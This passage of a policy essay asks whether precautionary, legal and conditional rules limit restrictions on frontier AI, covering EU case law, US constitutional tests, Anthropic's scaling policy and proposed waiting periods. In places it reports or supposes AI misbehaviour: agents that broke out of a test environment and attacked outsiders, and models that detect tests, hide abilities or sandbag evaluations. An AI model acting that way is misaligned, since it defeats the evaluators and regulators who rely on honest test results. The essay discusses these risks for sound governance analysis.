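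Taken literally, strong precaution would forbid both testing rules for AI and a worldwide pause, so it would not lead from one to the other in the way the critics describe. It pushes towards ever more restriction only when people count the dangers of AI and ignore the dangers of restricting it.

Defenders of the principle reply that Sunstein is attacking a straw man, because most versions cover only severe dangers, and the harms from regulating and from not regulating are seldom equal. This reply is persuasive about asbestos but less so about AI, where restrictions also carry severe dangers, since delay leaves diseases uncured and enforcement might lead to tyranny.

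### The Anti-Catastrophe Principle

Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, proposed a narrower rule, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for catastrophic risks to which people cannot assign a probability. Regulators facing such a risk may do best to use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

The principle applies only when the possible outcome is catastrophic rather than merely harmful and its probability is unknown. If regulators can estimate the probability, they can go back to weighing expected costs and benefits. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that regulators should also choose the least costly means of achieving their aim. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) also defends such a rule on political grounds, because officials may delay without justification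 when precautions cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the lack of a justifiable estimate of extinction risk as a reason not to restrict people, but under Sunstein's condition about probability, that lack is part of what makes it reasonable to guard against the worst case. Discrediting the forecasters is therefore not enough to defeat the case for restriction, and may even help it.

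Maximin can give up a large possible gain to avoid a small possible loss, which is a well-known problem with the rule. For example, it selects an option that yields 7 or 6 over one that yields 15 or 5. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts maximin only under conditions adapted from John Rawls: the decision-makers don't know the probabilities, they care relatively little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and the options they reject have unacceptable outcomes that are realistic. An AI catastrophe would be unacceptable, but people with fatal illnesses care a great deal about gains above the minimum, so the case for maximin is weaker here than it first looks.

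The Anti-Catastrophe Principle does contain a limit, because maximin no longer clearly favours a precaution that could itself cause a catastrophe. Permanent control over the world's computers might cause one, while requiring a few developers to hold a licence probably would not. For precautions without this risk, only the least-cost condition constrains regulators, and only when a cheaper measure would protect people equally well.

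### Steel's constraints and a licence to train

The philosopher Daniel Steel has tried to build a usable rule on the weak form, starting from the requirement that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. Regulators then fill in a template: if a threat meets a certain *harm condition* under a certain *knowledge condition*, they should take a certain *precaution*.

Steel limits how people can fill in the rule by requiring proportionality, which consists of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means the version of the rule used to recommend a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

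For a licence to train frontier models, Steel's procedure might run as follows.

1. **Choose a safety target, and define harm as missing it.** Suppose the target is that no AI system should cause a million deaths, and that the rule also counts a million deaths from the precaution itself.
2. **Try the least demanding knowledge condition.** This is bare possibility. A frontier model might possibly kill a million people, so the rule recommends the licence. But the licence might possibly do so too, if it delayed a model that would have stopped a pandemic. The rule therefore also recommends against the licence, and this version fails.
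3. **Raise the knowledge condition until the contradiction goes away.** Suppose regulators ask for a credible mechanism with evidence for some of its main steps. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July showed that AI systems can break out of a test environment and attack outsiders, although the path from there to a million deaths is still a forecast. The claim that a licence would cost a million lives has less behind it at present. The licence passes, at least for people who find the partial evidence sufficient.
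4. **Look for something cheaper that meets the same target.** Stronger test environments and outside inspectors would address what went wrong in July, and nobody would need the power to refuse permission to train. If they are enough, the licence fails on efficiency. Its proponents would have to show that they are not, for instance because a model could become dangerous during training, before the inspectors get to it.

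Consistency is a limiting principle in the strict sense. A proponent who relies on thin evidence about the dangers of AI has to accept equally thin evidence about the dangers of restriction. A worldwide system for controlling computers could fail this test even where the licence passes, because there is plenty of evidence that governments abuse surveillance powers. The test doesn't require probabilities, which is an advantage over the net-effect calculation in cost-benefit analysis. The limit loosens as evidence about AI improves, because regulators can then set a higher standard of evidence that excludes the more speculative objections to restriction. That seems right, since better evidence should justify stronger restrictions.

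The precautionary principle does not specify whether regulators should judge AI systems one at a time or together, and the choice can change the result. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that each decision to develop a slightly more advanced system may add very little risk, while all such decisions together add a lot. Each system is then worth building when judged alone, and precaution may not even permit a ban, but the systems taken together call for caution. A licensing office would decide case by case, so it could approve every application on good grounds and still let the total risk grow.

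Vredenburgh's point also applies to restrictions. Each new power over AI developers may add almost nothing to the risk of tyranny, even if the powers together add a good deal. Officials who apply a consistency test to one measure at a time would miss this cumulative risk, which is close to what critics mean when they say the argument has no stopping point.

### European guidelines and the *Pfizer* ruling

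The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out how the Commission, the EU's executive, meant to use precaution. It is guidance rather than legislation, and it mainly concerns health and the environment. Before invoking the principle, officials must identify a potential harm and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as they can, and the evaluation must leave the size of the risk uncertain. Any measure they then take should meet five criteria:

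- **Proportionality:** it fits the chosen level of protection.
- **Non-discrimination:** it treats comparable situations alike.
- **Consistency:** it resembles existing measures in similar areas. (This is a different idea from Steel's consistency.)
- **Costs and benefits:** officials have compared acting with not acting, and not only in money.
- **Review:** officials re-examine it as the science develops.

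A training licence could probably meet these requirements. Europe already requires approval before companies sell medicines and pesticides, which puts the burden of producing evidence on the manufacturer. The Commission says, however, that this cannot be a general rule. A licence that covered private developers but exempted equally capable government projects without an objective reason would have trouble meeting the non-discrimination requirement.

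The guidelines also give officials wide discretion. Measures must not aim at zero risk, but a total ban may sometimes be "the sole possible response", in the Commission's words. Officials may take into account the views of a scientific minority if it is credible. They may keep a provisional measure, with no fixed end date, for as long as the data remain inconclusive and they consider the risk too high. How much risk is acceptable is a political decision.

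The courts have set a minimum standard of evidence. The EU had withdrawn its authorisation of an antibiotic in animal feed, fearing that antibiotic resistance would spread from animals to people, and the manufacturer, Pfizer, sued. In 2002 the Court of First Instance ruled that the authorities could act without conclusive proof and before the harm occurred. But they could not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", a passage quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, an article on the court's case law. They had to assess how probable the harm was and how serious it would be.

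The court in *Pfizer* rejected all of the company's claims, according to the summary by the UN's environment programme, UNEP, although the case is sometimes cited as a restraint on precaution.

Applied to AI, the minimum standard would exclude some arguments. When California's legislature considered a bill on frontier models in 2024, its own analysis said the bill aimed to prevent catastrophes from models "not yet known to exist". That aim would have been hard to defend before the EU court in Luxembourg. Attacks by autonomous agents have since stopped being purely hypothetical, but it is harder to say whether extinction still is. Arguments from extinction seem to fail the court's requirement to assess probability if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify a number. However, the Commission reads the international rules on food safety as allowing assessments that include facts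 nobody can quantify, so a careful qualitative report on how AI systems escape control might be enough.

Later European case law contains a more useful limit. Cuatrecasas' *Case Law*, a law firm's summary of rulings on pesticides, explains that authorities cannot demand proof that no risk remains before they withdraw or relax a preventive measure, because nobody can supply such proof. If courts treated AI like pesticides, a government could not require developers to prove that their models could never cause a catastrophe before lifting a ban on frontier training, however large the feared catastrophe was. The government could still ask for strong evidence of safety, but only evidence that a developer could in principle produce.

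### American tests for an approval regime

American courts have no general precautionary principle to apply to AI, and would ask instead who authorised a restriction and whose rights it affects. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined the likely legal challenges to an approval regime, in which developers need permission to train a model, release its weights or offer it over the internet, and to a system for classifying AI research as secret. Both authors favour restricting dangerous AI, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants frontier development halted, so the obstacles they concede carry some weight.

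The first legal limit is on agencies' authority. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of major political or economic significance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of its powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could run an approval regime. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for an executive order on AI in 2023, exists to secure supplies for national defence and would be a risky basis for restricting models. So Congress would have to pass a new law to create an approval regime. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about restrictions that bypass the normal processes of governance, and American law already makes it difficult to bypass Congress in this case.

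An agency with the necessary authority would still have to justify its rules, including which models need a permit and which tests they must pass. Under the *State Farm* decision of 1983, a court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms under the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, because engineers write and discuss them. They think courts probably won't protect weights, which are instructions to a machine, but expect them to protect text that people produce with a model. The Supreme Court has not settled any of these questions. If a restriction does affect speech, the justification the government must give depends on the kind of restriction.

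| Restriction | How a court might classify it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| A licence with tests for dangerous conduct | Neutral as to content | The rule is substantially related to an important interest |
| A licence with tests of what the model may write | Based on content | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| A ban on publishing research findings | A classic prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs | Publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage |

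Mark and Scher think a licence could survive either of the first two tests. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group from training designated terrorist organisations in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that those organisations were about to attack the United States. By analogy, a court might accept a licence meant to keep biological weapons from terrorists, but it might find the danger of losing control of AI too abstract.

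A licence that restricts speech also needs procedural safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. That last requirement is hard to reconcile with the regime Mark and Scher describe, in which companies must demonstrate safety before they get approval. American speech law, where it applies, puts on the state at least part of the burden of proof that the Wingspread conference put on the developer.

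The test for publication bans comes closest to a fixed limit because it requires a danger to be immediate as well as large. The lead-time argument is about dangers that are not yet immediate, so it should fail this test. But in 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, reasoning that some information is destructive enough to endanger free speech and life. The size of the danger apparently persuaded the judge to relax the test's other requirements. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the question. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative risks, even existential ones, would justify such a ban on AI research.

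### Whether states must regulate

All these tests concern what governments may do. Druzin and colleagues go further, arguing that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They regard precaution as a general principle of international law that has spread from the environment to health and technology. An international tribunal said in 2011 that states' duty of due diligence applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if scientific evidence is insufficient. Human rights treaties also oblige states to protect life. Druzin and colleagues conclude from this principle and these duties that states must act before the science is settled.

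Several authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite count against their argument. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general international law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst has argued that, in general international law, the principle applies only to the environment. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read a precautionary approach in a river treaty as reversing the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues also acknowledge a weaker reading, on which precaution permits restrictions but doesn't require them. That reading seems safer, at least until a court has applied the principle to something like AI.

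Even if the obligation exists, it requires only that a state do something, a point already made in Step 5 of the lead-time argument. A state could plausibly meet it with inspections, information-sharing and a research programme. Druzin and colleagues argue more specifically that governments should not authorise AI products until their potential adverse effects "are fully understood", including any existential threat. Nobody fully understands the effects of any general-purpose technology in advance, so the proposal, read literally, would keep every advanced model off the market indefinitely. It resembles the demand for impossible proof that European courts have rejected.

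### Restraint or restatement

The common element in these tests is that a restriction should go no further than needed. Whether that restrains anybody depends on what it is needed for. In an invented example, suppose that inspections would reduce the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe to 0.5%, that a licence would reduce it to 0.1%, and that a worldwide halt would reduce it to 0.01%. A lawyer looking for the least restrictive sufficient measure gets these answers:

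| Highest yearly risk the government will accept | Measure needed | Measure needed if every risk is ten times greater |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Inspections | Licence |
| 0.2% | Licence | Halt |
| 0.05% | Halt | None is enough |

Each measure in the table is proportionate in somebody's view. The proportionality test usefully rules out restrictions that are stricter than necessary, such as a halt where inspections would be enough. But how severe a restriction it allows depends on how large people think the danger is and how much of it they will tolerate. The Commission explicitly leaves the choice of how much danger to tolerate to politicians, so to that extent the test places no independent limit on the argument for restriction.

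Defenders of legal limits can reply that the law also governs how officials reach their decisions. An agency has to publish its reasons, a company can appeal, and a court can ask whether the evidence supports the rule. These safeguards apply whatever anyone believes about extinction, and they would make it hard to refuse a licence because a minister dislikes a company, or to keep a rule after the evidence for it had collapsed. They do much less to limit how severe a rule can be. The Commission notes that when EU institutions have broad discretion, judges look only for manifest errors, misuse of power or a clear excess of authority. A severe rule backed by a competent scientific report would therefore often survive.

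The procedures are also slow, so the lead-time argument can be used against them too. According to Mark and Scher, a major American rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 180 days open for public comment, and another 90 days in review. That adds up to between seven months and a year, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Mark and Scher warn that AI will have advanced by then, and urge Congress to exempt the new agency from White House review. Congress can also waive the comment period, and agencies can skip it for "good cause". A court accepted a claim of good cause for a 2003 rule on pilots' licences that the government issued in response to the September 2001 attacks.

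If AI improves as fast as Amodei says, the case for skipping these steps will get stronger just as the powers at stake grow. But Congress cannot waive the First Amendment or the constitutional right to due process, so a developer who loses the chance to comment on a rule could still challenge it in court on those grounds.

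## Rules that apply only once a model reaches a danger threshold

A conditional rule makes evidence of danger part of the restriction, whereas a court reviewing a restriction asks whether the evidence supports a rule already written. A conditional rule specifies in advance which capability or level of risk counts as dangerous, and it leaves developers free until a test shows that a model has reached that threshold, called the trigger. If the trigger stays fixed, the lead-time argument gains a stopping point, because the restriction never applies to a model that never becomes dangerous.

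Conditional rules also suit the lead-time argument, which supports starting early only on slow preparations. A government that has already drafted the restriction and trained its inspectors may need only weeks to act once the evidence appears. People who disagree about the future can also accept the same rule. Somebody who doubts that AI will ever run a laboratory without human researchers should expect a rule with that trigger to require little beyond the testing.

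### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies tried such rules before governments did. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind. It consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards against misuse and against theft of the weights. If the safeguards were not ready in time, it would pause development. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

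The commitments had some effect. Anthropic (2026) says they pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. The company also activated a stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. But on 24 February 2026 it removed the promise to pause.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the later requirements alone, since a RAND report had called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models in only two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic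 risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until it can too. Many of the stricter requirements for future models became recommendations for the whole industry.

How much this changed is debatable, because the old promise had an exception. From the second version of the policy on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders nevertheless believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

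Williams and Freund also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have placed heavy burdens on Anthropic, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Any company that decides when its own restrictions take effect has this problem, which is a good argument for having someone else decide.

### A government power to block releases

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed mandatory outside testing for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

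Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a framework that it released with the essay. Under one option, an agency could act only if it found one of four violations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was not qualified or not independent.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four areas, even with safeguards in place.

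A further option would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, and another would make it go to court for each remedy. These provisions limit the power to its purpose. For instance, an agency could not use it against a model that spread political falsehoods, because that is not one of the four risks. But the limit is fairly loose, because the framework gives no figure for a "significant" risk, and Anthropic expects both the list of risks and the requirements to change as people learn more.

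Only the last violation involves a finding that the model is dangerous. The others concern the testing itself and determine what happens when a test is late or incomplete. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a framework with the opposite default. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. So if overworked evaluators have not yet established whether a model is dangerous, this framework may allow its release even if it is dangerous, and Anthropic's may delay it even if it is harmless.

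Amodei's proposals have also become stricter. The June essay said that much more aggressive measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material, but that it was too early to propose them. By November Amodei wanted the government to be able to block the training and internal use of models as well as their release, and had also proposed a speed limit on AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* had reported that even the June ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

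Critics could reasonably call this the escalation they predicted. Amodei's defence is that the evidence changed over the summer, with faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face. He also wrote that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Someone who believes in conditional rules should ask for more restrictions when the evidence gets worse. But an outsider can distinguish that from the escalation critics predicted only if the condition was measurable beforehand, and the June essay did not say how to recognise an AI that resembled nuclear material.

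The proposed law would not set an upper limit either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei describes it as a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. The law professor Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, wanted firmer limits, with intervention only against "proven, empirical risks" at the frontier and sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it. A conditional rule could easily include a sunset clause, but requiring proof is incompatible with the lead-time argument unless proof of a dangerous capability counts as proof of a risk.

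### The Institute for Progress's five criteria

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to pace automated AI research. The letter did not specify what pacing would involve. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what "pacing" meant, so opponents could accuse its supporters of aims they did not have.

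The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed that the government first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to spreading the benefits of existing AI or to making further automation safer. IFP points out that AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

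Until then, IFP would accept only measures that meet five criteria. They should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely;
4. avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

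These criteria rule out many measures. A broad ban on new data centres fails the second, and an immediate pause would probably fail the third. The fifth, like the corrected cost-benefit rule, excludes some measures because restriction has dangers of its own. IFP's third criterion is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but easier to meet because it allows policies with small downsides as insurance.

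The criteria limit what governments should do in the near term. IFP says the trade-offs "would look very different" if companies automated their research and serious risks followed, and it leaves the thresholds to future analysis. So a sceptic who accepts the criteria today does not know what they might lead to. IFP answers that doing nothing is also likely to lead to severe restrictions. If the dangers appear and no careful plan exists, frightened voters will demand action and politicians may choose something crude. This is an argument for preparing mild restrictions in advance, since they take longer to design than severe ones.

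### Compute shares and a ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Eli Lifland works, came to a similar view of preparation but was willing to go much further. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) sets out four options for American law.

| Option | What companies would have to do | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers | It is only a stopgap |
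| Minimum compute shares | Use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research | It gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak |
| Older models only | Use only models at least nine months old for AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Ceiling on risk | Keep their estimated existential risk below a maximum, such as 1% a month | It depends on the assessors' judgement |

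The second option would let a company use 5% of its computing power to make models more capable. Companies would have to publish their safety research, because a regulator could not reliably tell it from capabilities research. A company that passed off capabilities research as safety research would then be paying for discoveries its competitors could use.

The AI Futures Project suggests starting with the simplest option, the pause, and moving on to better ones as the government learns to run them. An unprepared government would therefore begin with the most severe measure on the list, which supports IFP's worry about crude responses.

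Only the ceiling on risk makes the restriction depend directly on how dangerous a company's work is. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of people permanently losing control of their future. The 1% figure comes from an illustration in which the most dangerous period runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period would last a year and a half and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The AI Futures Project guesses that a risk ceiling in the United States could cut that chance to around 40% while the country stayed ahead of China. Divided among three companies, the 40% comes to roughly 1% each per month.

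If the period still lasts 18 months, three companies would run the risk 54 times, and at 0.94% each time the total comes to 40%. But pacing is meant to lengthen the period. If it lasted 30 months, a risk of 1% per company per month would add up to about 60%. A law that sets only a monthly ceiling therefore doesn't limit the total risk.

The 1% ceiling is also extremely high by ordinary standards, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. The FAA allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The ceiling reflects what the United States might achieve in a race with China, and the government could raise it if China sped up. So a company could stay within the legal limit while doing something almost nobody would call safe.

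The AI Futures Project also recognises that government could abuse these rules. Minimum compute shares would apply equally to every frontier company, and auditors could check them fairly objectively. Rules based on risk estimates would track danger most closely but be the easiest to abuse, because a hostile official could punish a company through a biased assessment that nobody could prove was biased.

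The group is confident that strong restrictions should begin roughly when companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, though some would start them now. They all favour trying out moderate restrictions immediately, and one advantage they list is that starting early "sets a precedent that makes it easier to pace later". Critics fear that this precedent will lead to stronger restrictions.

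### The 60-to-90-day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a speed limit to address recursive self-improvement. After a company trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, it could not use the model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. AI companies have for years used AI for routine parts of their research, such as writing code to filter data, and Amodei did not want to forbid that. The waiting period was a way to draw a line between such routine use and a model that builds its successor without any human understanding.

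Suppose a company finishes training such a model on 1 March and the wait is 60 days. Its staff can test the model straight away. They can also continue research on new capabilities, but must use older models for it until 30 April.

A jump in capability triggers Amodei's rule, so nobody has to show that the model is dangerous. This departs from the idea of a danger threshold, but it helps because regulators often don't know where the danger begins. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives some theoretical support for such limits. In its economic model, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, and an adaptive cap on how fast it can grow gives the best worst-case guarantee, however the learning works. The result supports the form of Amodei's rule, but it does not imply that 60 days is the right number.

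Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimates that the rule's 60-to-90-day wait, if applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months.

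The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose each new model makes research 25% faster than the last. During a 60-day wait, the company does as much research as it could have done in 48 days with the new model, so it loses 12 days. Over ten models, it would lose 120 days.

Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If that is the aim, the proposed wait is much too short, and supporters of stronger restrictions have quickly proposed longer ones. The blogger annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would start with a shorter wait but allow it to be increased. The AI Futures Project's Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests six months as a stopgap.

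| Who would adopt or propose it | Length of the wait |
|---|---|
| annawang | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 |
| Anthropic, voluntarily | 14 days |
| Amodei, for a law | 60 to 90 days, with extensions |
| Westover | 6 months |
| AI Futures Project | perhaps 9 months |

The mathematician Häggström (2026) would consider none of these sufficient. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's 14 days to slowing to 85 when the driver should stop.

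A waiting period evidently has no natural length. Its defenders can still say that even a short one is useful because it gives companies practice and evaluators time to find problems. Lifland makes the first point about Anthropic's experiment, and estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept up, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks. The AI Futures Project also defends its nine-month version by saying that the rule has more effect if AI research speeds up sharply than if it doesn't. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will amount to much should therefore expect to lose little by it. That limits the burden of the rule, but not the length of the wait that officials might choose.

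### How far below the danger to set the trigger

A danger threshold has the opposite problem to a speed limit, because somebody has to know roughly where the danger is. It also has to sit below that point. Testing takes time, safeguards take time, and a test may underestimate a model. If D is the dangerous level on some scale of capability, g is how much the best models improve each month, t is the number of months needed to test and respond, and e is the possible error in the test, then the trigger should be no higher than

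D − (g × t) − e.

A rule that applies only once a model reaches a danger threshold becomes an immediate restriction if its safety margin is wide enough. Suppose that danger begins at 200 points, that testing and responding take three months, and that a test score may be 4 points too low. A regulator who expects models to improve by 2 points a month should set the trigger at 190, while one who thinks they might improve by 10 points a month should set it at 166. If the best current model scores 170, the first regulator can wait another ten months before restricting developers, but the second has to restrict them now.

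Anthropic's experience suggests that nobody yet knows how large a buffer to keep between current models and a dangerous threshold. Its first policy required a sixfold buffer. Anthropic dropped that figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine the right size precisely.

Westover thinks the uncertainty is a reason to restrict AI now. Westover compares waiting for a danger threshold to waiting to brake until the car is near a cliff, when the brakes may turn out to be weaker than the driver thought. Westover adds that someone could steal a model, or the methods for building one, before its owner has released anything dangerous. A trigger based only on planned releases would not cover such a theft.

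In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace defends wide margins by arguing that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little, and that a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. If both claims are true, it matters little that the margin is a guess. But the second claim is a political forecast, and the first depends partly on it, and also on how many people a delayed cure would have saved. Westover, who shares much of Grace's alarm, lists pausing for too long among the possible faults of danger thresholds, because an adversary might build powerful AI first.

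A more modest reply is that better measurement shrinks the margin. Faster and more accurate tests reduce both t and e, so the trigger can be set higher with the same protection. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, partly for such work. Both people who fear AI and people who fear regulation have reason to support this funding.

### Unclear results and models that recognise tests

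For some dangers, the available tests don't give a clear answer. Anthropic reported in February that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, and those results were ambiguous too. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

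Someone has to decide what to do when it is unclear whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in such cases. It had already changed its policy in October 2024 to replace a fixed set of tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold. This caution is sensible, but it considerably changes the original idea, which was to leave a model alone until a test showed danger. The developer now has to show that the danger is absent.

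If a government took the same step, the result would depend on how strict it was. Westover writes that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. A strict regulator would have to refuse every such model until somebody found out how. Westover expects regulators to accept weak arguments instead, because of the pressure to keep AI progress going, and companies to continue as before with official approval. Supporters of danger thresholds can reply that early cases are easier, because a developer can often show that a model is too weak to do serious damage. Anthropic expects the first arguments about sabotage to rest largely on such limitations, but this reply will hold only while models stay weak.

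Test results are even harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. It might behave well because it is being observed, or hide an ability that would trigger restrictions. Anthropic's policy says that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing", and for this reason the company makes no guarantee about sabotage by its models. A model has no obvious reason to fake a bad result, so a bad result can still show that a restriction is needed, but a good result becomes weaker evidence that the model is safe without one.

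One reply from proponents is to examine more than the finished model. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would look at how a company trains its models as well as how the models perform, and Anthropic says it will study models' internal workings. A related problem is that a company could train a model to do badly on tests of AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on such tasks, to bring out what it can do, and by having AI systems search the company's records for signs of the deception.

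These methods make cheating harder without eliminating it. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a safety assessment, Anthropic's policy recommends treating the evidence as possibly tampered with and demanding very high standards of proof. If regulators followed that advice, the burden on developers would grow as models became more capable, even if the models behaved well.

### Who can move the threshold

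Most of these problems leave officials room for discretion, and so does the wording of Amodei's waiting period, which sets no limit on extensions. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for decisions to block a model, to avoid arbitrary or secretive judgements. Lifland replies that contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor. Lifland still supports the power to block, arguing that the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's safety against their own interests.

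One can accept that reply and still limit the agency's discretion. A law could, for example, let the agency extend a wait to 180 days and require a vote of the legislature for anything longer. It could also require a published finding about the particular model for each extension. The court review and equal treatment in Anthropic's June framework would also help. These provisions cannot ensure that the judgements are correct, but they can prevent a 60-day rule from becoming a pause that no one voted for.

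Anthropic provides the clearest record of how thresholds change over time, and most of the notable changes have loosened them. In October 2024 it reclassified a threshold for AI that can survive and copy itself as a checkpoint, which would prompt more testing instead of stricter safeguards. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the group of company insiders from whom they had to protect the model weights. The February 2026 version of its policy raised the threshold for automated AI research from the ability to do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher to the ability to fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses.

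Anthropic gave reasons for most of these changes, and some are persuasive. For example, it had concluded that the early self-copying threshold did not call for the stricter safeguards. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the February version, but came to think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it would not keep. They note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards and now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

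This history is evidence against the claim that thresholds only ever tighten. It is weaker evidence about governments, because Anthropic was revising limits on itself and bore much of the burden of keeping them strict. An agency that lengthens a waiting period puts the burden on others, and its officials may expect more blame for a disaster than for a delayed cure. But AI companies would lobby the agency, and a government that feared losing to China might loosen its limits as Anthropic did. A legal threshold would at least remove one pressure Anthropic faced, since its American competitors would have to obey it too.

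## Compute caps and the monitoring of chips

Applying a danger threshold requires establishing how dangerous a model is, which nobody yet does reliably. A compute cap avoids this problem by limiting the amount of computation used to train the model. An inspector who knows how many chips a company will use, and for how long, can check in advance whether a planned training run would exceed the cap.

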